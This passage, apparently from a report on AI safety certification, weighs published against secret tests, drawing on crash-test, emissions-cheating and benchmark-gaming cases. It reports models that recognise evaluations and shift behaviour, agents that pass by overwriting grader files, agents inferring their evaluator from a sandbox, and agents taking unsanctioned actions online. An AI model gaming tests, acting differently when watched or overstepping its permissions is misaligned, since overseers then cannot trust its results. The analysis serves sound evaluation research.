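If the certifier publishes the 100 tests, the developer fixes those 100 behaviours as long as L is at least 1, and it ignores the other 900. If the certifier picks 100 at random and keeps them secret, each behaviour has a 10 percent chance of being tested, so the expected loss from leaving it unfixed is 0.1 × L. The developer then fixes all 1,000 if L is at least 10, and none otherwise.

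| Penalty per failure | Published test | Secret test |
|---|---|---|
| L = 5 | Developer spends 100 and fixes 100 behaviours | Developer fixes none, because it expects to lose 500 and repairs would cost 1,000 |
| L = 20 | Developer spends 100 and fixes 100 behaviours | Developer spends 1,000 and fixes all 1,000, because it would otherwise expect to lose 2,000 |

Publishing a test is better when the penalty is weak, but keeping it secret is much better when the penalty is strong. Lazear similarly concluded that students who find learning hard do best if they know exactly what the exam requires.

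The certifier can also choose something in between. With L = 5, it could announce that it will draw its 100 tests from a list of 500 behaviours. Each behaviour would then have a 20 percent chance of being tested, and 0.2 × 5 = 1 is just enough to make the developer fix all 500. AILuminate works roughly this way, naming its hazards but hiding the official prompts.

If a system has 1,000 faults and a published test checks for 100 of them, the developer can fix only those 100 and get a perfect score with 900 faults left. A developer that ignores a secret test fails all 100 items, so buyers at least see an accurate score.

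The example simplifies by assuming that the developer can find all 1,000 behaviours, and that each costs the same to fix and does the same harm. If one dangerous behaviour costs 3 units to fix, a secret test with L = 20 won't get it fixed, because the expected penalty is only 2. The certifier would do better to announce that it will always test for that behaviour. The example also gives the developer only two choices, to fix a behaviour or leave it alone. A real developer might build a product that behaves well only during the test, or retake a secret test until it passes by chance.

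### The untested side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), funded by American insurers, crashes new cars and publishes ratings. In 2012 it introduced a test in which 25 percent of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Carmakers knew the procedure, and 13 of them changed the structure of 97 models. Nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a "good" rating.

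IIHS later tested whether passengers had benefited too. Its engineers crashed seven small SUVs, all with good driver-side ratings, at 40 miles per hour on the passenger side (IIHS, *Small overlap gap*, 2016).

| SUV | Do both sides look alike under the bumper cover? | Passenger-side result |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Yes | Good |
| Buick Encore | Yes | Acceptable |
| Honda CR-V | Yes | Acceptable |
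| Mazda CX-5 | Yes | Acceptable |
| Subaru Forester | Yes | Marginal |
| Nissan Rogue | No | Marginal |
| Toyota RAV4 | No | Poor |

The passenger-side crash pushed the RAV4's structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin than the driver-side test had, and the car's door came open. The Forester and the CX-5 also held up much worse on the passenger side, though they looked symmetrical and a visual inspection would have missed the difference. Their makers had probably used stronger or thicker material on the driver's side alone.

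Some of the difference has innocent causes. The parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's side of any car. IIHS thought normal variation between crashes could explain the small gaps for the Tucson and the CR-V. It had also encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly.

A second check suggests that the incentive was the main cause. IIHS ran its older test, which uses 40 percent of the car's width, on the passenger side of a CR-V and a RAV4, and both did well. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car, so manufacturers who sell worldwide have to strengthen both sides. No other organisation ran the narrower test. Two cars make a small sample, but the RAV4 protected its passenger well in the older test and badly in the narrower one, which nobody regularly ran on the passenger side.

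The published test still did a lot of good. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* found that drivers of cars with a good rating were 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with a poor one. The estimate comes from police-reported crashes and adjusts for driver age and sex and vehicle type and weight. Carmakers responded again after IIHS added a passenger-side test in 2017. Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reports that five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating in a later round.

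These results fit the published-test column of the table on penalties. Manufacturers fixed what IIHS had announced it would test, which saved lives, but they left the rest until IIHS announced a test for that too. IIHS might have got both sides of the vehicle fixed sooner by choosing at random on the day which side to test, but it never tried this, so its study can't show that secrecy would have worked better.

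### Volkswagen's recognition of the emissions test

A car has to protect the dummy to pass a crash test, but Volkswagen found a way to pass emissions tests with cars that broke the limit on the road. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls fully on for the test and reduced them in normal driving, when some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Worldwide, about 11 million vehicles had the software, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing record, *Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Allegations* (2016).

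The official emissions test was easier to detect because it was public and predictable. The EPA's notice to Volkswagen lists signals, such as speed and running time, that "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure" (quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*).

But a secret test in the same laboratory might have missed the cheating too. Michael Horn, the head of Volkswagen's American business, told Congress that the software used the steering wheel as one of its signals that a car was being tested. Nobody turns the wheel while a car runs on rollers, so software that monitors it can recognise a laboratory test even if the EPA keeps the sequence of speeds secret.

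Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road. After they published their results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical issues and recalled nearly half a million cars, but California's regulator found that the repaired cars still exceeded the emissions limit. The company confessed in 2015, when regulators refused to approve its next models until it explained the results. It later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil claims. The risk of such penalties did not deter the people who wrote the software, presumably because they thought the chance of discovery was close to zero.

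The EPA kept its published test and added unpredictable ones. In *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, a letter to all carmakers, Bunker (2015) told them to expect extra testing under conditions that drivers might reasonably meet in normal use, and reminded them that they had to supply production vehicles on request. "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are," another EPA official said, according to Good Morning America. Manufacturers therefore know what standard to build for but can't be sure which conditions the EPA will test under.

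### A compiler that knew the benchmark

Gaming can also fall between honest improvement and fraud. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry consortium, publishes programs that measure how fast a computer runs. Computer makers run these programs on their own products, so they have the code and data in advance.

One of the ten programs in a widely used part of the set converts documents between formats. In a note on a result for an xFusion server, SPEC (2023) ruled that an Intel compiler had used prior knowledge of this program's code and data to speed it up, with a technique of "narrow applicability". SPEC stopped publishing results that used the technique but left the old ones in its database with a warning. That warning now appears on more than 2,600 results, according to TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*.

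ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared an affected server with one that had a newer, faster processor and a version of the compiler without the technique. The newer server was faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on the tenth, the document converter. ServeTheHome estimated that the technique raised the overall score by less than 10 percent. Because the overall score is the geometric mean of the ten results, one program must run about 63 percent faster to raise it by 5 percent on its own (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

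Unlike Volkswagen's cars, these servers did what the test measured. They ran that program faster, but a customer with other software would have seen little of the improvement. The browser makers who added obscure functions for Acid3 did much the same. By the time the owner published the warning, Intel had dropped the technique from a newer version, so the warning came too late for anyone who had already bought a server because of its score.

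### Test items in the training data

Intel's engineers had to write code to exploit the benchmark. An AI developer can gain the same advantage by accident through contamination, because the internet text it trains its models on may include published test items and their answers.

To check for contamination, a developer can search its training data for the test items, but reworded copies are easy to miss and outsiders rarely have access to the data. Test authors can put a canary string, a unique run of characters, in every file. Developers can then filter those files out, and a model that can recite the string has probably seen one of them. An evaluator can also give a model part of an item and ask for the rest, or compare the model's scores on old public items with its scores on new private ones. This comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard, which was a problem with FrontierMath's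 holdout set.

OpenAI used the recitation method on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software. OpenAI built this set of 500 problems in 2024 by having engineers remove the faulty items from an earlier benchmark. Each problem comes from a public software project written in Python, and a model passes if its fix satisfies tests that it can't see. Most leading developers reported their scores on the benchmark for a year and a half. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, explains why the company has stopped reporting scores and urges other developers to stop too.

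OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns to vary its approach. Another model judged how much the tested model had revealed, and OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5 had given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem in at least some cases. Gemini could give the substance of a problem's description and fix from its identification number alone.

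OpenAI's other reason was that many of the tests were wrong. It audited 138 problems that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the problems. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need, and in 18.8 percent they checked for functions that weren't in the problem description.

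These faults made contamination more useful to a model. One problem's tests look for a function named "get_annotation", although the description doesn't mention that name. A skilled programmer who had never seen the original repair would probably choose another name and fail, while a model that had memorized the repair could pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it recalled in its written reasoning which version of the software had introduced a feature that the description didn't mention.

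The audit covered the problems that were hardest for o3, so the share of faulty problems in the whole set is probably well below 59.4 percent. But the audit found about 82 faulty problems, which is 16 percent of the 500. A model that solved every other problem would score about 84 percent, and the best published score was 80.9 percent. OpenAI did not establish how many points contamination had added to any model's score. Still, its finding is more credible because it exposed its own model as well as its competitors'.

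OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a stopgap. It is also partly public, and OpenAI found contamination in it, though less often and in a milder form. In the longer term, OpenAI wants tests that experts write in private. The case for hiding test items is even stronger for a safety certificate, because an agent that has memorised them may be no safer.

### Models that react to the tester

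Hidden items protect a test from memorisation, but a model can sometimes recognise a test it has never seen. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that leading models were good at telling tests from real conversations in a study by Apollo and the training programme MATS, which used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived people when Apollo tested it that year, but Apollo could not rule out that this was partly because the model recognised it was being tested.

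A model may also react to who seems to be asking. In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study of this with the research organisation Transluce. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can show the model the user's email address. They kept the tasks the same and changed only the apparent user, choosing from 280 identities in four equal groups:

- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers
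- people with invented names at the same employers
- celebrities from outside AI
- ordinary Americans, as the baseline

The model answered 100 items in each of four tasks for each identity. The tasks were choosing what to do in an ethical dilemma and rating its confidence, estimating its chance of solving a hard problem, grading another answer, and responding to requests that might be harmful.

When the user seemed to be a well-known person in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving a hard problem. Its grades fell by an average of 0.11 points out of 10. These shifts are small but very unlikely to be due to chance. Invented names paired with the same employers produced weaker shifts in the same direction, so the employer had some effect and the famous name added to it.

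A few individuals made a much larger difference. For Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own actions fell by 5 points. It was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious and 8.1 points more likely to give substantive help. For the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more suspicious. The average outright refusal rate for well-known people in AI hardly changed.

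Zhong and colleagues then repeated two of the tasks on 24 models from six families, comparing Askell with ordinary users. Confidence fell in 22 models, and the fall was statistically significant in 16. Reading the models' reasoning would have revealed little, since in the main experiment the model mentioned the possibility of a test in only 1.5 percent of trials and the user's identity in 0.84 percent. Recent GPT and Claude models rarely mention either, even when their answers change.

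Zhong and colleagues didn't find these shifts obviously harmful, and nothing suggests that a developer deliberately trained them in. The shifts matter for certification because many safety tests use invented people and companies, and such tests can't show how a model treats a real person it recognises. If a well-known safety researcher runs the test from a personal account, the result may differ from what an ordinary customer would get.

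Keeping test items secret doesn't stop an agent from recognizing a test while taking it. Even if the custodian of the coding agent's 400 tasks has never let anyone see them, the agent has to read each task to do it, along with the user's name, the files and everything else on the computer. If the files look fake, or the address belongs to a known assessor, the agent may behave more carefully than it would for a customer. The UK AI Security Institute has already seen an agent work out the institute's name from inside a sandbox. A secret emissions test of Volkswagen's cars would have had the same weakness if it was run on rollers.

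An assessor can repeat some test items with different users and surroundings and see whether the answers change. It can also compare the test results with what happens after release, using customers' incident reports or logs they have agreed to share. Road tests made this kind of comparison for cars, but they are harder to copy for AI because an assessor can't give an agent access to a real company's backups to see whether it deletes them.

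### Undisclosed attempts at a leaderboard

Private control of a test also lets a developer take it many times and publish only the best result. Chatbot Arena, now run by the company LMArena, shows how this can happen. Anyone can type in a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model, and a model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win about 64 percent of the votes between them. Users keep asking new questions, so a developer can't simply memorise a fixed list.

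*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that the operator let some companies test several unreleased versions in private and withdraw the ones they didn't want. Meta had 27 such versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. The paper found none from academic laboratories.

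Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions of a model are equally good, because each score contains some luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error on each score was about 20 points, so chance alone could explain the gap, and a company could have published the higher score. With 27 identical copies and the same margin of error, the best score would on average be about 20 points too high. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

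Private versions also collect users' questions, which a company can train on. The researchers estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7 percent. When the researchers experimentally raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The added data brought little benefit on other tasks, so training on it came close to gaming the test.

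Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters models of its own and began the study after noticing that one of its models appeared in few comparisons. That gives them a grievance, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their motives.

The operator, LMArena, disputed much of the paper. According to The Decoder, it said it tried to meet every developer's request for testing and denied that entering many versions automatically brings an advantage. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it objected to a claim that open models made up only 8.8 percent of the leaderboard and gave the figure as 40.9 percent. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, because Singh and colleagues counted fully open models separately from those with only downloadable weights, and their two shares of the data add up to 38.6 percent.

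LMArena had a better case against the claim that private testing can add 100 points. It said the numbers behind the claim had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena, and they did come from a simulation. The paper also gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

In reply to the main charge, the operator said that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a company can still try dozens of versions and release the one that scored best. Counting only votes cast after the release would remove the part of the score that came from luck, but the company would still have chosen the version that best suited Arena's voters, who may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one.

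The operator's code and millions of its users' interactions were public throughout, but neither listed the attempts each company had made. Singh and colleagues asked the operator to publish every score permanently and to limit private versions to a disclosed number, such as three at a time.

A safety certificate needs the same rule even if its test items are secret. Suppose the coding agent damages files in 2 percent of tasks, twice the limit. The certifier draws 400 new hidden items for each attempt and passes any agent with no more than 4 failures. The agent has about a 10 percent chance of passing each attempt. If its developer can report only the best attempt, the chance of a pass rises to about 64 percent with 10 attempts and about 94 percent with 27. If the certifier counts all 27 attempts together, it should find about 216 failures in 10,800 items, or 2 percent, and the agent fails.

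## Whether open or closed tools measure more accurately

A test can give the wrong result even if nobody has gamed it. Supporters of open tools say outsiders will catch such errors because they can read the code, while defenders of private tools say accuracy comes from paying experts to check the work. Which side is right depends on whether the error is in the test items, the scorer or the settings of the computer that runs the harness.

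### Three scores on the same questions

In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, ran a public leaderboard that gave Meta's LLaMA a far lower score than Meta's own paper had reported. The test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the testing software. Three public programs ran the same questions but worded the prompts and marked the answers differently.

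The prompts looked nearly identical. Berkeley's original program opened with a line naming the subject. Stanford's program, HELM, kept that line and put "Question:" before each question. The program from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, dropped the subject line and put "Choices:" before the answers.

The marking differed more. A language model assigns a probability to every word or fragment that could come next. Suppose the right answer is B, and the model gives 40 percent to the word "Zygote", 30 percent to "B" and less to the other letters.

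- The original program compared only the four letters, so B came out on top and the model got the point.
- HELM took whatever the model was most likely to write, which was "Zygote", so the model got nothing.
- EleutherAI's program compared the probabilities of the full answers, each letter together with the text after it. That meant combining the probabilities of many fragments, so the length and wording of an answer could affect the result.

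| Model | Original program | HELM | EleutherAI's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 percent | 63.7 percent | 48.8 percent |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 percent | 57.1 percent | 52.7 percent |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 percent | 25.6 percent | 33.3 percent |

LLaMA clearly beat Falcon on two programs and lost to it on the third. GPT-NeoX did little better than the 25 percent expected from guessing, except on the third program.

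The differences were all in the runner and the scorer, so an outsider could have found them without seeing any of the questions. But people looked only after two published scores conflicted. In a public discussion on Hugging Face, a contributor who had described most of the difference offered a change that brought EleutherAI's program close to the original. The programmer who had implemented MMLU for the LLaMA paper also explained its prompt format there. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a leaderboard that publishes every prompt and every prediction.

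### Scaffolds, memory limits and luck

Small changes in wording affect current models' scores less on simple tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that one open model scored between 74 and 80 percent on 198 questions under different prompts and settings, a range that chance could explain. Agents are more sensitive because they need a scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. On SWE-bench Verified, the coding test that OpenAI has since abandoned, switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking.

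The connection to the model can affect results just as much. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on one agent benchmark between its own interface and a standard one. Epoch AI found that some hosts of open models returned empty or cut-off replies. In a safety test, a reply that breaks off before the dangerous part could be mistaken for a refusal. An assessor can use the developer's own service as a reference, but Epoch warns that it often protects data less well. Assessors who want to keep test items secret may therefore avoid it, which can make their measurements less accurate.

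Even the test computer's memory affects the score. Anthropic noticed that its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public set of tasks for agents, didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded those amounts, while the official system let tasks exceed them temporarily. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment in which its engineers ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit.

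Under strict enforcement, 5.8 percent of tasks failed because of the computer. Tripling the allowance cut that to 2.1 percent but hardly changed the score, since most of the affected agents would have failed anyway. Removing the limit raised the score 6 points above the strict setting because agents could use methods that need a lot of memory. For example, on one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of Python packages, which crashes a small machine before they have written any code, while others write the mathematics themselves and need very little memory. On SWE-bench, whose tasks are less demanding, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

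Internet access can affect scores more than memory does. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, ran another coding test, SWE-bench Pro, with restricted access to the internet and to each project's past changes. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent because the model had been looking up many of the fixes.

Some of the variation in scores is due to chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score from a single run per task could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Repeating the test reduces this error, but ten runs cost about ten times as much as one.

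Errors of this size would far exceed the coding agent's 1 percent limit. They could also make the agent look safer than it is, since an agent that runs out of memory and stops can't delete anything.

Anthropic found the memory problem because both the benchmark and its leaderboard were public. Any outsider with enough computing power could have done the same without studying the individual tasks. Reading the code might not have been enough, since the published requirements didn't specify how strictly to enforce the limits. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points until the settings are documented and matched. A certificate should therefore state the memory, time and network settings as well as the name of the harness.

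### Faults in open agent benchmarks

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic check of agent tests. It checks ten popular open-source benchmarks against a checklist and uses experiments to confirm suspected faults. Seven benchmarks had flawed tasks, which an agent could pass without the relevant skill or fail despite having it. Seven had flawed scoring, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting results. The table gives five examples and how an outsider might have noticed each fault if the test items had been secret.

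| Benchmark | Fault | Effect | Could an outsider find it without the items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline customer service | Counted doing nothing as success on tasks that were meant to be impossible | An agent that did nothing scored 38 percent | Yes, by running such an agent |
| SWE-Lancer, programming jobs | Agents could overwrite the files that checked their work | An agent could score 100 percent without solving anything | Yes, by inspecting the sandbox |
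| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | Varied the numbers in the test data but not their arrangement | Scores about 31 points too high | Yes, by reading the scorer |
| WebArena, use of websites | Accepted irrelevant additions and some empty replies | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 percent too high | Partly, by submitting empty replies |
| OSWorld, tasks in the Chrome browser | Websites had changed since the authors wrote the tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low | Probably not, beyond noticing a fall in scores |

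The agent that did nothing on τ-bench beat one built on GPT-4o, which managed 35 percent.

Zhu and colleagues also repaired CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites and so resembles a safety test more closely. In one kind of attack, the intruder tells a database to pause if a guess about its contents is correct, then times the reply. The scorer looked for the pause command in the database's log, but the command could appear there without having run. This alone inflated scores by 32.5 percent. The researchers suspected another fault because agents kept succeeding at one type of attack, and they found that the agents could reach the target server by a shortcut. Cybersecurity experts confirmed that the repairs had removed a large overestimate. Here the errors made agents look more dangerous than they were, so a certifier might have rejected a safe one.

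Zhu and colleagues chose only open-source benchmarks for this check, so the study gives no error rate for private tests and does not show that open benchmarks are worse than closed ones.

Openness also helped with repairs. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), version 2.1 of the benchmark fixed 28 of its 89 tasks, and many of the fixes began with reports from users. The AI developer Z.AI contributed to 11 of the fixes. One task specified one database language while its scorer required another, a mistake that is very hard to find without seeing both the task and the scorer. After the repairs, each task could be solved by at least one agent, so some tasks that had seemed too hard for any agent had been broken.

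Most of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, are secret, so it had to rely on its owner, Epoch AI, to find errors. On 11 May 2026, a year and a half after the benchmark's launch, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) shows that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems the following month and removed 12. The errors may be due more to the difficulty of research mathematics than to secrecy.

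### Wrong answers in the key

Even a test owner who recruits experts can miss errors in the answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems supplied by specialists, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. To avoid relying on a judge model, the researchers asked for numerical answers that were hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra initially appeared to get several problems wrong, but when the researchers checked these with the specialists, they found the mistakes were in the specialists' own solutions. With the key corrected, Astra had solved 49 of the 50.

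Nobody outside the project could have found those mistakes while the problems were secret, and most physicists couldn't have found them even if they had seen the problems. The mistakes came to light because a capable model's answers differed from the answer key. The paper has now published the problems, so other specialists can check them, but the problems can no longer serve as a hidden test.

The same mistake would be worse in a test for dangerous knowledge. Suppose an item asks how to solve a technical problem in making a pathogen, and the answer key is wrong. A model that gives the correct method fails the item, so it looks less dangerous than it is. The owner may be relieved by the low score and not investigate further. The owner should therefore ask experts to examine every item on which several strong models give the same answer and that answer differs from the key.

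Checking only the apparent failures creates a bias, because it can raise a score but never lower it. That did little harm in *TheoPhysEval*, where a model was unlikely to match a long number by accident. But many safety items are scored only as pass or fail, and a faulty scorer can easily match a carelessly written answer key. Reviewers would therefore need to read a random sample of the coding agent's passes too.

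### A public grader and a closed one

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited physicists to audit six physics benchmarks. They examined 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol and attributed only 19 to the model. In 194 cases the question or the official answer was faulty, and in 95 the scorer rejected a correct answer.

The benchmark PHYBench has a public scorer that compares the form of two mathematical expressions. For the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P, the model answered P/(3√6), and the key gave √6P/18. Both equal about 0.136P, but the scorer gave the model zero. Because the auditors had the scorer, the key and the model's answer, they could show that 40 of the 56 answers they examined from this benchmark had failed for similar reasons. Publishing the scorer made these mistakes traceable but did not prevent them.

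The audit team could only partly audit CritPt, another of the six, because its owners withhold the answers to its 70 public questions and its scoring service reports only a total. The testing company Artificial Analysis had published a score of 32.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Physicists on the audit team worked out their own answers to 56 of the questions, and by their marking the model scored 82.6 percent before they had repaired any question.

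The choice of questions can't explain all of that gap. Even if every point in the published score had come from those 56 questions, the model would have scored only about 40 percent on them (0.323 × 70 / 56). The rest must come from differences in how the two teams ran the model or marked its answers. Ansari and colleagues suspect mistakes by the official scorer, like those they had found elsewhere, but they also gave the model software tools, which may have helped. Without the official answers or a mark for each question, they couldn't determine the cause.

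These audits give only indirect evidence on whether commercial or open safety tools are more accurate. A direct comparison would run both kinds on the same agents, some with planted faults, and count the faults each tool missed and the safe agents it failed. None of the audits did that, and most of the benchmarks they examined measure skill rather than safety. The audits show that outsiders can trace errors more easily in an open tool, but not that open tools make fewer errors.

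### What money and expertise add

Permission to look for errors is of little use to people who lack the time or knowledge to find them, and private owners can pay for both. In the *TheoPhysEval* study, running Astra on all 50 problems with internet access cost about $116, but specialists who could recognise a subtle mistake in their own field were scarce. Even experts sometimes disagree. In the audit by Ansari and colleagues, two reviewers examined the same 196 questions from four of the benchmarks and disagreed about the source of the error in 56, so a third review had to decide.

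Developers have the staff to audit benchmarks. OpenAI's engineers audited SWE-bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a stopgap, and their *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. A developer has an interest in blaming the test for its model's failures, but outsiders can check the claim against the tasks that are public.

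Even owners who value openness have to keep some tests private, such as detailed tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Only vetted experts can check the questions in these tests, so accuracy depends on hiring enough of them and letting them overrule the people who wrote the test. The owner can be a company or a government, as long as it can afford the experts and gives them that authority.

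A private owner can also correct an item on the day someone reports it, without a public debate, but open projects aren't necessarily slow. Terminal-Bench has reached version 4.0, which fixed 19 more tasks, removed eight and set new memory limits by Anthropic's method. Users can now tell from the version number what to do after an update. If the first number changes, they must rerun the test. If the second changes, they can regrade the old answers, and if the third changes, the scores remain valid. A certification scheme could use the same system to show which certificates need a new test.

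Public ownership doesn't guarantee a well-run test either. In July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, AI agents under evaluation took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. The institute now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test. It is also adding checks that tasks are specified correctly and can be solved by the intended route, because faulty instructions had misled agents in some runs. METR is due to review the incident independently. Publishing the runner's code would not have prevented the incident, because the problems lay in how staff had set up one evaluation.

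### What outsiders can check when the items stay hidden

*MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of calculations in medical physics, shows that a test can be open in many respects without revealing its questions. It publishes the scorer and the programs that generate the questions, but keeps the key that produces the official set secret. It also publishes coded commitments that fix the content of that set, so questions can't be swapped later without detection. For every model, it releases the result on each item under a coded name, so anyone can recompute the accuracy figures.

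The makers don't publish the models' responses, because these repeat the hidden questions. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the scorer marked a particular response correctly. They can try the scorer on practice questions, and the makers offer to rerun certain analyses on request. An outsider could catch an arithmetic mistake or a scorer that rejects equivalent numbers this way, but would have to trust the makers about how the scorer marked an unusual response to a hidden question.

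For an AI safety certificate, this suggests that the test harness's owner should pay independent experts to check the parts outsiders can't see, including the hidden items, the answer key and a sample of the judge model's decisions. The owner should also publish how many errors the experts find. The public can check the runner, the scorer's code, the computer settings and the statistics at little cost to the owner.

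Outsiders could also run simple dummy agents through the hidden test. An agent that does nothing will pass the coding agent's file test, so the certificate should also report how many tasks an agent completed. Another dummy could erase everything it can reach outside the user's folder. It should fail all 400 items. If it passes 30, something is wrong with those items or their scorer, and outsiders can find this out without reading any of the items.

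## Whether paying for and supplying a test gives control over it

Outsiders can run dummy agents through a hidden test only if they can pay for the computing and the developer lets them use the model. An open licence provides neither, so a company that supplies the money, the computing or the model may have more control over a test than whoever owns its code.

### Promptfoo and Petri

Two widely used open-source test tools moved in opposite directions in 2026. On 9 March, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software attacks AI applications to find weaknesses such as data leaks. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the software, as had teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500. Both companies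 promised to keep developing the open-source version, and the founders added that it would still support models from many companies.

In May, Anthropic gave ownership of Petri to Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that also helps develop Inspect. Petri tests models for tendencies such as deception and cooperation with harmful requests. It came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and the company has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

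Petri uses three models. The auditor makes up and acts out a situation, the target is the model under test, and the judge reads the transcript and scores it. To test the coding agent, the auditor could pose as a customer with a full disk and invent the computer's replies to each command, so no real backup would be at risk. If the agent tried to erase the imaginary backup, the judge would mark the transcript as a failure.

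Version 3.0 made the auditor and the target separate components, so testers can adjust one without changing the other. It also has an add-on called Dish, which makes the test harder to recognise by using the instructions and scaffold the target has in real use. An outside tester may need the developer's help to get the instructions and scaffold.

Before the sale, Promptfoo belonged to its founders and investors, who wanted to make money but didn't sell a leading AI model. OpenAI sells such models, and many Promptfoo users test them against competitors' models. As owner, OpenAI would decide which faults the staff fix first and how soon they support a rival's new model. It could keep every promise in the announcement and still be slow to add attacks that work well on its own products. Neither announcement suggests that it plans to do this, but customers would have trouble telling whether bias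 had influenced its priorities.

Anthropic gave up control of Petri by handing it to Meridian, a nonprofit. Anthropic said this would keep the tool independent of any AI lab and make its results credible across the industry. But it didn't say who funds Meridian or who chooses its directors, and a nonprofit can depend on one donor as much as a company depends on one customer. Epoch AI, for example, had no model of its own to promote, but it took OpenAI's money for FrontierMath. Meridian could clear this up by listing its donors and explaining how it appoints its board.

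Users who dislike either owner can copy the code and continue it under another name. The owner can close future versions but can't take back the copies people already have. Finding people to maintain the copy is difficult. Promptfoo had a staff of 23, including salespeople, and Inspect Evals couldn't get public funding for three people.

A copy of Petri still needs models to act as auditor and judge, and the most capable ones belong to AI companies. If an assessor uses Claude as the judge, Anthropic can change the scores by updating Claude or retiring the version the assessor relied on, even though it no longer owns Petri. A certification scheme could reduce this risk by using a judge with downloadable weights, or by checking one company's judge against another's.

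### Twelve African projects

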